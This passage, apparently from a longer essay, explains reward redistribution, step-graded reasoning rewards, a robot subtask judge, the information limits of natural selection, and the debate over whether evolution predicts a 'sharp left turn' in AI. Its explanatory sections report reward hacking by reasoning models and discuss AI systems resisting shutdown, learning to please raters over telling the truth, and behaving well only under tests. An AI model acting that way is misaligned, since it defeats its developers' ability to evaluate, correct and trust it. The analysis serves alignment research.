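The redistributed rewards add up to 1. The agent learns at once that the key was valuable, while temporal-difference learning would need many episodes to carry that information back from the treasure. Walking in a circle earns nothing because it doesn't change the prediction. Apart from the constant 0.2 at the start, the rewards are calculated in the same way as in potential-based shaping without discounting, with the learned prediction as Φ.

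Arjona-Medina and colleagues found that RUDDER learned much faster than temporal-difference and Monte Carlo methods on artificial tasks with delayed rewards. It also improved on a standard algorithm in Atari video games, most clearly where rewards came late.

The prediction network has to learn from the same late rewards as the agent. If every episode fails, it correctly predicts failure at every step and has nothing to redistribute. It can also mistake a sign of success for a cause. If skilled players happen to pause before a winning move, the network may learn to reward pausing. The method limits the damage by adding any difference between the predicted and actual results at the end. This cancels the credit for pausing if the agent then loses, but the correction arrives as late as the original reward.

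### Grading the steps of an argument

For language models, a correct step of reasoning is the equivalent of progress towards a goal. A process reward model is a network that grades each step of a written solution, whereas an outcome reward depends only on the final answer. The network's grades cover whole steps, so they are coarser than a teacher's grades for single tokens.

*Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) found that feedback on each step and feedback on the final answer led to similar numbers of wrong answers on school mathematics. Reducing faulty reasoning behind right answers, however, required feedback on the steps or a reward model that imitated it. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) described a process reward model trained on about 800,000 human ratings of single steps. The model was used to choose the best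 of many solutions to each of a set of competition problems, and 78.2% of its choices were correct, compared with 72.4% for a model trained on final answers.

Lightman and colleagues used their grader to choose among finished solutions, which is easier than providing rewards for training. A grader used only for choosing can fail when a solution happens to exploit its mistakes. Training makes such solutions more common because it reinforces whatever the grader overrates.

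Gao and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, found that language models can behave like the circling bicycle. Their models learned to repeat steps that were correct but unnecessary. If each correct step earns 0.9, a five-step solution earns 4.5, and adding 20 unnecessary steps raises the total to 22.5. One of their remedies replaces each step's reward with the difference between the rewards of neighbouring steps. The intermediate rewards then cancel in the sum, as changes in potential do, so padding a solution no longer raises its total.

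In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a report on its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 that listed process reward models, which grade intermediate steps, among its unsuccessful attempts. Its researchers found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to tell whether an intermediate step is right. Automatic labels were not good enough, and human labels were too expensive to collect at scale. They also said that using a learned grader inevitably leads to reward hacking, where the model earns high rewards without doing the task well, and that retraining the grader takes more computing resources. They still considered such graders useful for ranking finished answers. The final model learned reasoning mainly from rewards that simple rules could check, such as whether the answer was right.

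In *Stop Summation*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) traced the fault to how the learner combined the grades. They reported that training collapsed almost immediately when the learner added up the rewards for all future steps. They replaced the sum with the minimum, so a solution is worth only as much as its weakest remaining step. In the example above, 25 steps at 0.9 are then worth no more than five, and a single step at 0.2 lowers the whole solution to 0.2. Models trained this way matched those trained on checked answers in about 30% as many updates. Their best model also used checked answers for a tenth of its training problems, which further reduced the gaming.

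Another way to make gaming harder is to keep updating the grader. Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, continually retrained their grader on the model's latest attempts, using only the correctness of the final answers as labels. This means no one has to rate steps by hand, and retraining can correct the grader soon after the model starts to game it in a new way. They reported faster learning and better final results than with outcome rewards alone.

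DeepSeek's experience is therefore strong evidence against training on a fixed grader whose rewards the learner adds up, but weaker evidence against process rewards in general. The successful methods of 2025 still checked the final answer and used process rewards as a supplement. In 2026, much of the work on dense feedback used distillation or self-distillation instead of a separate grader.

### A judge of subtasks for robots

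Steps are easier to define clearly in robotics, because picking up a cup or opening a drawer has a visible result. In *Recover, Don't Just Continue*, Pan, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that judges such subtasks could help train a robot. They used RynnBrain-8B, which processes images and text, as the judge. To create failures for its training, they replayed successful simulated runs with one thing changed, such as the height at which the gripper closed, so they knew the cause of each failure.

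They then used the judge's yes-or-no verdicts on subtasks as a reward, in addition to the reward for completing the whole task. They trained π0 and π0.5, two models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements, on tasks from LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tests. For comparison, Pan and colleagues repeated the training with no judge and with the same judge before its special training. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

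| Robot model | Judge | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | None | 66% | 69% | 65% | 42% |
| π0 | Untrained | 62% | 66% | 62% | 38% |
| π0 | Trained | 65% | 70% | 64% | 49% |
| π0.5 | None | 86% | 78% | 79% | 56% |
| π0.5 | Untrained | 82% | 75% | 75% | 52% |
| π0.5 | Trained | 85% | 79% | 77% | 63% |

The trained judge raised success on the long tasks by seven percentage points for both models, but made little difference on the three sets of shorter tasks. This is what one would expect if the judge mainly helps with credit assignment. On a short task, the final reward already arrives soon after the decisions that led to it, so a verdict on each subtask adds little.

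The untrained judge lowered success by three or four points in all eight comparisons. In a separate test of whether it could tell if a subtask was complete, it was right in only 23.6% of navigation cases and 31.9% of manipulation cases, compared with 79.6% and 81.2% for the trained judge. Pan and colleagues describe the test cases as failures, so the low scores suggest that the untrained judge often classified failed subtasks as complete. In training, it would then have rewarded the robot for failing. The researchers added the verdicts directly to the reward, not as changes in potential, so the theorem gave no protection against these mistakes.

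The seven-point gain on the long tasks could easily be due to chance if each percentage came from 100 attempts, but probably not if each came from 500. Chance is a less likely explanation because the same gain appeared with both robot models, although both experiments used the same judge and the same simulated tasks. The judge was scored on a different set of tasks, so its scores don't show how accurate it was on LIBERO or how accurate a judge has to be before it helps.

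## Natural selection, where the verdict is a lifetime's offspring

Natural selection has no designer to add feedback on subtasks, as a robot's designer can when the final reward comes too late. Its feedback is the number of offspring each organism leaves, which is final only when the organism stops reproducing. That number combines the effects of everything the organism inherited with a large amount of luck. An error here is a variant that stays common although another available variant would reproduce better.

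Selection can correct such an error without any record of what is wrong. If owls catch pale mice on dark rock more often than dark mice, the share of dark mice grows over generations, although nothing measures fur colour or works out which change would help.

Effects that come after reproduction give natural selection almost no signal. An inherited disease that kills people at 70 hardly changes how many children they have, so selection barely acts against it, however much harm it does.

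### How long a small advantage takes to spread

The simplest model has a very large population and two variants of one gene, A and B. A carrier of A leaves 101 offspring for every 100 that a carrier of B leaves. If p is A's share of the population and s is its advantage, here 0.01, the odds of A change in one generation to

p′/(1 − p′) = (1 + s) × p/(1 − p)

For A to go from 1% of the population to 99%, its odds have to rise from 1/99 to 99, a factor of 9,801. If the odds grow by 1% per generation, this takes ln(9,801)/ln(1.01), or about 920 generations.

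| Advantage of A | Generations from 1% to 99% | Humans, at 27 years per generation | *E. coli*, at 6.6 generations per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96 | 2,600 years | 15 days |
| 1% | 920 | 25,000 years | 4.6 months |
| 0.1% | 9,200 | 250,000 years | 3.8 years |

The last column uses the pace of an experiment that the biologist Richard Lenski began in 1988 with twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Every day his laboratory moves 1% of each population into fresh sugar solution, where the bacteria double between six and seven times before the sugar runs out. It also regularly freezes samples, so it can thaw an ancestor years later and grow it in competition with its descendants. In *Long-Term Dynamics of Adaptation in Asexual Populations* (2013), Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski reported that after 50,000 generations the descendants grew about 70% faster than the ancestor. Roughly half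 of that gain came in the first few thousand generations.

In the model, A's share changes by about s × p × (1 − p) per generation, so selection is slow when a variant is rare or when nearly everyone has it. A needs about 240 generations to rise from 1% to 10%, another 440 to reach 90%, and another 240 to reach 99%. A recessive variant, which has an effect only in individuals with two copies, spreads far more slowly at first, because when its share is 1%, only about one individual in 10,000 has two copies.

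Selection in this model never overshoots, unlike the players in the Beer Game. Each generation's offspring come from a population that already contains the effects of all earlier selection, so no earlier correction is still waiting to take effect. The delay is long when measured in years but close to zero when measured in updates, as it is for a firm that waits for the result of each change before making the next.

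### Drift

Luck also changes A's share. In a population of 10,000 where half carry A, a 1% advantage raises that share by about 0.25 percentage points per generation, while chance differences in family size typically move it 0.5 points up or down. In a population of 100, chance moves it by about 5 points, twenty times the effect of selection. Geneticists call these random changes drift. In a large population they partly cancel over many generations while the effects of selection add up, but in a small one the better variant may disappear before that happens.

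A new mutation starts as a single copy. In a population of N individuals with one copy of each gene, the chance that it eventually takes over is approximately

(1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

For a mutation without any effect this becomes 1/N.

| Population | No effect | 1% advantage | 1% disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2% | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| 500 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.0001% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 2.0% | practically zero |

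In the population of 50, the harmful mutation is more than a third as likely to take over as the helpful one. In larger populations the harmful mutation hardly ever takes over, but the helpful one still disappears 98% of the time, nearly always while it is rare. The same improvement therefore has to arise about 50 times, on average, before it spreads. This wait is in addition to the 920 generations. Gradient descent has no such wait, because it can change every parameter at every update.

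### How many bits selection can add per generation

In a real population, thousands of genes vary at once, and each organism's number of offspring is a single result that depends on all of them. This limits the information available about each gene, just as a single verdict on a long episode limits the information about each decision. The essay *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* gives the example of parents who have 16 children, of whom two survive to reproduce. Selecting two of 16 provides log₂(16/2) = 3 bits, shared among all the genes under selection.

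The geneticist Motoo Kimura derived a stricter limit in 1961. If a variant spreads from one thousandth of the population to all of it, selection has produced a result that had a one-in-a-thousand probability by chance, a gain of about 10 bits. Kimura related this gain to how far the average individual's reproduction falls short of that of the best-adapted individual. On his estimate, the average individual leaves about 18% fewer offspring than the best, and selection then adds 0.29 bits per generation. The 10-bit replacement would therefore account for all the gains of about 34 generations. Robert Worden reached a similar conclusion in 1995, even for sexually reproducing populations. He put the limit for any one part of an organism's body or behaviour at a small fraction of a bit per generation.

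In David MacKay's model, a population without recombination, the mixing of two parents' genes in their offspring, gains at most roughly one bit of information per generation. Sexual populations, which do recombine, can gain up to the order of √G bits per generation, where G is the number of genes.

A small calculation shows where the difference comes from. A hypothetical population has 1,000 individuals with 10,000 genes each. Every gene has a better and a worse version, equally common at first, and each better version adds the same amount to fitness. The individuals start with 5,000 better versions on average, with a standard deviation of 50, and only the fitter half reproduces in each generation.

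If offspring are copies of a single parent, then after ten rounds of halving almost all the survivors descend from the best original individual, which had about 5,160 better versions. Improvement then stops until new mutations appear. With recombination, a child can inherit the strengths of both parents and surpass them. The first round raises the average by about 40 and later rounds raise it by a little over 30, so after ten rounds the average is about 5,320 and still rising. The gain per round is proportional to the standard deviation, which grows as √G.

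Like MacKay's model, the calculation assumes that the genes' effects simply add up. Worden rejects that assumption as unrealistic. If fitness depends on particular combinations of genes, recombination can also break up a good combination.

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general bound that explains much of the disagreement. They measure information by how far selection has shifted the probabilities of different outcomes from what mutation and drift alone would produce. By this measure, applied to genotypes, the copying population in the example gains at most 10 bits in ten generations, and the recombining one gains about 30. Their bound, which covers the state of the whole population, is

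gain per generation ≤ k × N × C, where C = Σ x · w · log₂(w)

The sum runs over the genotypes in the population. Each genotype has a share x and a relative fitness w, its expected number of offspring divided by the average. If half the population leaves no offspring and the other half leaves twice the average, C is 1 bit. The factor k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 if both parents of each offspring undergo selection. The bound therefore allows up to N times as much as the early limits, although a population may gain much less.

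Hledík and colleagues attribute the early, stricter limits to models that left out chance. If a new variant exists in one copy and only its carrier reproduces, the variant takes over in a single generation. The cost and the gain are both log₂(N) bits, so the gain is one bit per unit of cost. Weak selection changes the outcome less, but its cost is far lower, and the gain can reach N bits per unit of cost. Much of the cost of strong selection comes from making the variant spread quickly, which adds nothing to the final result.

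For humans, they calculate that the bound would allow 600 million bits, a tenth of the genome's capacity, to accumulate in about a million generations. That is 600 bits per generation, about 2,000 times Kimura's figure. They think humans are unlikely to have accumulated this much, because some selection was probably strong and some of it reversed earlier adaptation.

Selection also has to maintain what it has gained, because mutation keeps undoing it. Hledík and colleagues simulated a population of only 40 with 1,000 genes, each with a better version that gave an advantage of 1%. Drift in such a small population is so strong that no single gene reliably keeps its better version. Selection still maintained 88 bits of information about the trait as a whole, or 0.088 bits per gene, which corresponds to about two thirds of the genes having their better version, rather than the half expected without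 selection. Small populations can therefore adapt well in traits that depend on many genes, even though individual genes often have the worse version. In further simulations, populations without recombination maintained less information for the same amount of selection.

### When the environment changes first

These calculations assume that the better variant stays better. If a variant has reached 99% of the population when the environment changes and gives its rival a 1% advantage, most individuals will carry the worse variant for the next 460 generations, or over 12,000 years in humans.

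Selection may never catch up if such changes keep coming. Suppose the environment alternates between favouring A by 1% for 100 generations and favouring B by 1% for 100 generations. In a large population where the two variants are equally common halfway through one of these periods, A's share swings between 38% and 62%. It peaks when the environment turns against A, and the worse variant is in the majority half the time. More stable conditions reduce the problem. If mutation keeps both variants above 1% and the environment changes only every 10,000 generations, the worse variant is in the majority less than 5% of the time.

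A butterfly population in a Nevada meadow adapted to one change and died out after the next, as Singer and Parmesan (2018) describe in *Lethal Trap Created by Adaptive Evolutionary Response to an Exotic Resource*. Edith's checkerspot, which has one generation a year, originally laid its eggs there on a small native plant, *Collinsia parviflora*. Cattle ranching brought in a European plantain, on which more caterpillars survived. Females differ in which plant they prefer, and their daughters inherit the preference. During the 1980s, researchers recorded a growing preference for plantain in the population, and eventually all of the butterflies depended on that plant.

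In 2005 the ranchers removed their cattle. Grass grew around the plantain and shaded it, the caterpillars became too cold, and within a few years the population went extinct. Butterflies that used *Collinsia* later recolonised the meadow.

The evaluation signal was accurate every year, since plantain was the better plant while the cattle grazed. But selection had removed the variant the population needed after 2005, and a few generations were not enough to evolve it again. Singer and Parmesan conclude that the population could have survived if some females had still used *Collinsia*. They had predicted the danger, reasoning that ranchers can change how they manage land faster than butterflies can evolve.

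### Combinations that pay only when complete

A steady environment can also leave selection without a useful signal if an improvement needs several mutations that do nothing on their own. After about 31,000 generations, one of Lenski's twelve populations began to feed on citrate, which had been in its solution from the start. In *Historical Contingency and the Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population of Escherichia coli*, Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) thawed earlier samples of that population and let them evolve again. Only bacteria from after generation 20,000 evolved the ability, which suggests that an earlier mutation had made it possible but was not enough to produce it.

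Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, simulated an extreme case of this problem. Each organism has a neural network with 20 possible connections, and one gene controls each connection. The gene can be 1 (connection present), 0 (connection absent) or ? (a switch the organism sets by learning). Only one combination improves reproduction, so 19 correct connections are no better than none.

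If each of the 20 genes were 0 or 1, a random organism would have a 1 in 2²⁰ chance, or about one in a million, of having the right combination. A population of 1,000 would produce one such organism roughly every thousand generations. Even then, the combination would seldom survive mating. If the mate had the right version of ten of the genes and each child took each gene at random from either parent, only one child in 1,024 would inherit the full set. In the simulation, evolution without learning never solved the problem.

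With learning, each organism has 1,000 trials in its life. On every trial it sets all its switches at random, and if the complete network is right, it stops and keeps those settings. Its expected number of offspring is then proportional to

1 + 19 × (trials remaining)/1,000

An organism that never succeeds has a value of 1, and one born with the right combination has a value of 20. The population starts with 1,000 organisms. On average, half of their genes are "?", a quarter are 1 and a quarter are 0.

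An organism with even one wrong fixed gene can't succeed, however long it tries. The chance of having no wrong fixed genes is 0.75²⁰, so only about three of the first 1,000 organisms can learn the combination, and these typically have 13 or 14 switches. Even so, there is a 43% chance that at least one organism in the first generation succeeds. The population makes a million trials per generation, and each is almost as useful to the search as a new organism with random fixed genes.

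Learning therefore gives selection a slope to follow. The next table applies the formula to organisms without wrong genes. The last column gives the increase in offspring from replacing one more switch with the right fixed gene.

| Switches left | Chance of success in 1,000 trials | Average offspring (failure = 1) | Gain from fixing one more gene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1% | 1.01 | 0.9% |
| 15 | 3% | 1.29 | 22% |
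| 12 | 22% | 3.1 | 58% |
| 10 | 62% | 7.9 | 48% |
| 8 | 98% | 15.2 | 15% |
| 5 | nearly 100% | 19.4 | 1.6% |
| 1 | nearly 100% | 20.0 | 0.1% |

An organism with ten correct genes and ten switches leaves almost eight times as many offspring as one that fails. Without learning, its ten correct genes would have given it no advantage. *Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024), a commentary on the simulation, likewise says that learning makes an incomplete set of the required genes useful. The advantage also survives mating more easily, because a child with a mixture of correct genes and switches can still learn the rest. Hinton and Nowlan found that a successful organism had more than one successful child on average with learning, but fewer than one without it.

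In the Baldwin effect, which the psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed in 1896, over generations selection can make innate what earlier organisms had to learn. What an organism learns does not enter its genes, so learning affects evolution only by changing how many offspring the organism has. Evolution is the slow outer optimisation loop, and it shapes learning, the faster inner loop.

The same table shows why the process doesn't finish. An organism with one switch needs two trials on average, so fixing the last gene saves about one trial in 1,000 and raises the number of offspring by only 0.1%. In a very large population, a gene with that advantage takes about 9,200 generations to spread from 1% to 99%. In a population of 1,000, drift influences the gene about as much as selection does. Hinton and Nowlan saw very little selective pressure to fix the last few connections. Good learners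 make up for the remaining errors in their genes, so selection barely acts on those errors. The pressure to remove them would be greater if learning were slower or more dangerous.

The organism also has to recognise the right network when it finds it, and Hinton and Nowlan point out that this ability must exist before the Baldwin effect can begin. It gives the inner loop a fast proxy for reproductive success, which in the simulation is always right. An animal that learned from an unreliable proxy might stop at the wrong network, and its learning would then guide evolution less well.

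How much the Baldwin effect matters in nature depends on how often useful traits have no beneficial intermediate steps. When each partial improvement helps, selection can make progress without learning, and Hinton and Nowlan concede that the effect is then of little interest. They chose their single rewarded combination, which they call unrealistic, because it makes the arithmetic clear. The citrate case shows that mutations without immediate benefit can matter, but the bacteria evolved to use citrate without this kind of learning, in about 31,000 generations.

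### Selecting networks for how well they learn

Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, replaced the random switches with gradient descent. Each network inherits its starting parameters, trains briefly on a task, and is scored on its performance after training. The next generation inherits the starting parameters of the three best networks, with small random changes. As in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, offspring do not directly inherit what their parents learned. Several earlier methods had passed trained parameters to the next generation.

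One task was to learn facts about things, such as that a canary can fly and sing. Each network trained for 100 epochs, or passes through the data, in each of 4,000 generations. The networks' measured performance didn't improve over the generations and sometimes got worse. But when Midler and Vazquez trained the evolved networks for longer, the networks reached the target accuracy in 148 epochs, while networks with random starting parameters took 1,597.

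In a second task, the network had to balance a pole for up to 1,000 time steps. Gradient descent and selection each reached the maximum alone, but the combined method averaged about five steps. That was no better than an untrained network, although the evolved network responded more consistently. A designer judging these networks by their scores during evolution would have missed whatever selection had changed.

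The faster learning also took a lot of training to obtain. With 100 networks per generation, the first experiment used about 40 million epochs to save roughly 1,450 in each later run, so it would take more than 27,000 later runs to save as many epochs as the experiment used. There is a similar trade-off in nature on a larger scale, but there every new organism benefits from the same inherited starting point.

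The evidence that selection caused the improvement is incomplete, as the journal eLife stated in its assessment. One reviewer asked for a comparison with a single network that repeatedly trains for a short time and receives random changes, without selection between networks. The reviewer also noted that evolution would have to prepare a brain for many tasks, whereas these networks evolved and trained on the same one. Another reviewer pointed to earlier methods that select or adjust starting parameters for performance after training, including one from 2018 that its developers presented as learning by the Baldwin effect. The experiment therefore supports an existing idea more than it introduces a new one, and it doesn't yet show that selection can produce networks that learn unfamiliar tasks faster.

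## The dispute over comparing evolution with AI training

One argument about advanced AI compares training with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, yet people use contraception, join celibate orders and eat for pleasure. Training that favours AI systems that score well may similarly produce capable systems that pursue something other than what their developers intended. A prominent reply is that the two processes have very different feedback. Selection shaped how brains learn, but it acted on one result per lifetime and could not edit what a brain had learned, while AI training changes a model's behaviour directly and often.

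### The sharp left turn

AI researchers distinguish a system's capabilities (what it can do) from its alignment (how far it pursues the aims its developers intended). In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares predicted that a system's capabilities will at some point extend to fields far outside its training, but its alignment will not. He calls this the "sharp left turn".

His main evidence is human history. Humans reached the moon although no ancestor had ever reproduced more by building better rockets. Their aims did not keep pace with their abilities. Early humans, who could not reason about their genes, ate because they were hungry and had sex because they enjoyed it, and both usually led to children. When their descendants learned to reason about genes, they kept pursuing the same pleasures rather than eating and mating for the sake of their genes, and they invented condoms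 so that they could have sex without having children.

Soares also gives a reason to expect the same in AI. Accurate reasoning helps with nearly every task, so many kinds of training push a system towards the same skills. But these skills serve almost any aim, and nothing equally general pushes a system towards the aims its developers prefer. A sagging bridge will correct an engineer's false belief about steel, but not the engineer's wrong aims. Some pressure may even work against the developers, because a system can achieve almost any aim better if nobody switches it off. A trained habit of accepting shutdown would therefore conflict with whatever else the system pursues. According to *Sharp Left Turn*, an essay on the idea, many readers missed this mechanism and took the term to mean only that capabilities generalise further than alignment.

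Soares imagines a developer who trains systems in games and simulations to follow instructions, accept removal from the game and answer moral questions correctly. The systems pass every test, but then their capabilities increase sharply and the training against resisting shutdown stops working. He therefore thinks good answers to moral questions are little evidence either way. He admits that, as a result, people who doubt him now will probably see little to change their minds until it is too late.

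### Pope's reply, premise by premise

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, accepts that human abilities jumped but attributes the jump to peculiarities of evolution. His argument runs as follows:

1. An animal learns throughout its life, but what it has learned disappears when it dies. Only its genes carry over.
2. Learning is much faster than selection. At two updates per second for 20 years, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates while selection makes one.
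3. Culture allowed people to pass on some of what they had learned. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.
4. Human abilities therefore jumped because learning began to accumulate. Brains themselves had improved gradually.
5. AI developers don't run billions of learning steps, make one outer update and then delete the learner. They spend most of their computing on training one large model, which keeps what it learns.
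6. AI training therefore has no comparable store of wasted learning to release, and the human jump is no evidence that AI will make one.

Premises 2 and 3 depend on the relative speed of the two loops. Premise 1 is about inheritance, and faster feedback would not change it. A species with a new generation every day would still lose what each animal had learned. Premise 5 depends partly on speed and partly on what the outer loop can change. Gradient descent adjusts the parameters that produce a model's behaviour, whereas selection adjusts genes, and a genome with a capacity of about six billion bits cannot set each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections. Even with a new count of offspring every day, selection could not have removed a particular belief from a particular brain.

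The figure of 100,000 is rough. It is 1.2 billion divided by 10,000, rounded down from 120,000, and it assumes that one brain update is worth one round of selection. Pope thinks the brain's updates are probably worth more. But Hledík and colleagues calculated that their bound would allow selection to add up to 600 bits per generation in humans. If selection achieved that and each brain update added one bit, culture would be only about 200 times as fast. That gap is still large, but the number of updates alone is a poor measure of how much each process learns.

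Premise 1 is also too simple. Young animals of many species learn by imitating their parents, and beavers inherit dams. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn*, an essay that tries to reconcile the two sides, cites Jan Kulveit's point that researchers don't agree on which innovation made human culture so productive. It could have been symbolic language, more accurate imitation or new social structures. If other species also passed on some of their learning, Pope must also explain why only human culture became so productive. A change in the brain is one candidate, and that would weaken premise 4.

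For premise 5, Pope cites experiments with AI systems that have an inner and an outer loop. A well-known method from 2017 used 10 to 40 times more computing in its inner loop than in its outer one. In 2019, researchers removed nearly all of the inner loop's computing and got about the same performance. Pope concluded that a disparity of even a few orders of magnitude between the loops was implausible, because it would waste computing. He was writing before most of the work on training models with long chains of reasoning.

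Pope answers the argument about human aims separately. He argues that every person learns from birth, guided by the brain's own reward signals and prediction errors. Ancient and modern people are therefore separate training runs on different data, so their different behaviour is unsurprising. On this view, evolution did not train humans in one environment and then release them into another. This reply doesn't depend on the speed of feedback. It is compatible with another comparison, in which evolution shaped the brain's reward system much as a developer chooses a training signal, and in both cases the learner's aims come from what the signal rewards in practice.

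### Mowshowitz's response

Pope's post won first prize in an essay contest held by the funder Open Philanthropy, which prompted the writer Zvi Mowshowitz to reply. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (Mowshowitz, 2023) concentrates on three things that Pope says a developer would have to do to repeat the human jump: deliberately build an inner learner with an objective that does not mention human values, give it billions of times more optimisation power than the outer loop, and let it run without supervision. Pope compares this to using landmines as hubcaps.

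Mowshowitz considers these conditions much stronger than necessary. An inner learner could arise unintentionally, and it would need to be better than the outer loop at the relevant tasks, but not a billion times better. Supervision can also be present but ineffective. Reproduction, for example, has always limited culture, since religious orders that forbid children stay small, but he thinks it limited culture more effectively when culture changed slowly. The outer loop kept its old pace while the inner one accelerated, so more could go wrong between corrections. He offers no measurements, but this point is the most relevant in the exchange to feedback delay.

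Pope answered in a comment that his three conditions described only a jump with the same causes as the human one. He had not claimed that they covered every way an AI system could acquire the wrong aims. The two positions are compatible on this point, since AI could reach a similar result by a different route from evolution's.

Pope and Soares also disagree about how strongly the human jump supports the idea that optimisation processes in general tend to produce sudden jumps. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that this tendency exists. As Pope reads Soares, the human jump would be almost certain if it did and almost impossible otherwise, so observing the jump should raise the 20% to nearly 100%. Pope thinks culture made the jump almost certain either way, so the figure should stay at 20%. If culture alone would have produced such a jump half the time, the figure rises to 0.2 /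 (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or 33%.

Mowshowitz asks readers to imagine that civilisation had improved steadily over millions of years and that people had consciously tried to have as many descendants as possible. He argues that this would have made a sharp left turn in AI seem less likely, so the actual history must make one seem more likely. Pope replied that such a history is close to impossible and would overturn most of his views about optimisation. Mowshowitz has the stronger argument here unless the cultural explanation is certain, and the disagreement over what made human culture take off is a reason to doubt it. The claim of "no evidence" is therefore too strong, though the evidence may well be weak.

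Pope expects alignment methods to survive most advances in capability. He compared eight such methods with eleven recent advances and expected no catastrophic conflict between any pair. For example, a change in a model's architecture might disrupt the settings for training on human ratings, but ordinary engineering could fix them. Mowshowitz objects that all of this evidence comes from systems with similar capabilities, whereas the disputed prediction is about far more capable ones. Pope accepts that progress could become very fast if AI systems do AI research or gather their own training data, but he argues that this would be a sharp left turn only if alignment also failed.

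### Whether evolution failed

Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, rejects the claim that evolution's outcome was a failure. If evolution's measure of success is the number of copies of human genes, humans have done more than 10,000 times as well as a typical species of great ape. By that measure, it matters little that few people think about their genes while eating. Cannell adds that if intelligence regularly destroyed the wish to reproduce, there should be ruins left by other intelligent species that died out. He acknowledges that this evidence is biased, since people could not discuss the question if their own species had died out in this way.

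Commenters on Cannell's post replied that he had chosen the wrong measure. Selection within a population favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whatever happens to the population's size. Suppose a gene makes animals fight over nests, and its carriers always leave 1% more offspring than their neighbours without it. The gene will spread even if the population halves once every animal has it. Cannell answered that selection between groups opposes such genes, and that humans are not a failure on any reasonable measure. One critic countered that anyone who waits for an extreme result and then says it was the goal will never find a misaligned optimiser.

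Both sides can be right about the facts, since humans are numerous and most do not try to maximise their share of the next generation's genes. For a developer, Cannell's point suggests that a system with unintended aims could still produce good results for a long time, as hunger and lust did for human reproduction. Whether the good results continue depends partly on the feedback delay. Another commenter predicted that, through selection, groups that want more children would eventually replace groups that have few. That would take at least several generations, and ten human generations take about 270 years, during which technology and culture can change again.

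It may also be a mistake to treat fitness as a target. Biologists calculate fitness from how many copies each variant leaves, and it changes with the climate, the predators and the other members of the species, so humans had no fixed goal to depart from. But rewards in reinforcement learning can shift too, especially if several agents are learning at once. The argument from evolution also depends only on the weaker premise that a process can select for one result and produce organisms that pursue another. The objection does support using the word "misaligned" for AI rather than for people, because AI developers have intentions that a system can fail to carry out and natural selection doesn't.

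### The argument without evolution

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, published a review of the debate in 2025 that keeps part of Soares's conclusion but drops natural selection. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* recounts how he replaces it with an intelligent designer called Ev, who sets up humanity's initial conditions and then leaves for 100,000 years. Unlike natural selection, Ev knows what she wants and could correct people if she were present. People learn and invent without her, and their aims may have moved far from hers by the time she returns.

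This version depends on autonomous learning, in which a system improves without a teacher by working out which of its ideas make sense. Byrnes had raised the subject in comments on Pope's post, which Mowshowitz cites. He noted that humans can learn this way, as could AlphaZero, a program that mastered board games by playing against itself, but that the language models of the time could not. He expected future language models to acquire the ability. Pope added in his rejoinder that a system can teach itself only where it can tell its better outputs from its worse ones. The rules of chess determine who won, but many other fields have no equally reliable way to judge results.

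The story of Ev avoids Pope's objections about genes and death, and makes the length of the designer's absence the central issue. But it is weaker as evidence, because it illustrates a mechanism and does not report a real event. A developer who inspects a system every day is hardly in Ev's position, though one who leaves it to learn unsupervised for months may be closer.

### When frequent correction helps

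All of this leaves open whether frequent feedback would have taught humans to aim at reproduction, or would teach an AI system the aim its developers intended. A simple calculation shows when it can. Suppose two possible aims would produce good scores in training, and only one is intended. The training signal favours the intended aim by

average advantage = q × g

where q is the share of evaluated cases in which the two aims lead to different behaviour, and g is the average extra reward for the intended behaviour in those cases.

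For example, a developer wants a model to give true answers, but the model could instead learn to give answers that human raters believe. If the raters are right about every training question, q is zero. The two aims then produce the same answers and scores, so the signal can't favour either, even with a thousand times as many updates.

Suppose the aims lead to different answers for one question in 1,000, and the raters have been told the truth about those questions. With a reward of 1 for an approved answer and 0 otherwise, the average advantage is 0.001. A gene with that advantage takes about 250,000 years to spread through a human population. A training run with a million graded answers would include about 1,000 questions that separate the aims and could get through them in days, so the frequency of feedback matters a great deal here. But if the raters get those questions wrong, g is −1,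 training on the same 1,000 questions makes the model better at pleasing them, and more frequent feedback entrenches the error.

Pope's point about frequent updates is therefore strongest against errors that the training signal can detect. It does not show which aim a model will learn when two aims score equally well, because that depends on what the model has already learned and which aim is easier to learn. Soares sees nothing that would draw a system to the intended aim. Pope expects training on an action in one situation to make similar actions likely in similar situations. Current models are also first trained on an enormous variety of human writing, which gives them more to build on than genes can give a newborn brain. This is less reassuring for situations very unlike any in training, which are the ones Soares worries about.

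A developer can also raise q on purpose, for example by asking questions that most raters get wrong but whose answers are known. Natural selection could not design such a test, and Soares agrees that people who foresee the difficulty have a better chance than natural selection did. But to design the test, the developer has to guess what the unintended aim might be. And if a capable system recognises tests and behaves as intended only during them, as Soares fears, q will stay near zero in tests and become large elsewhere.

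### Reasoning, memory and learning during use

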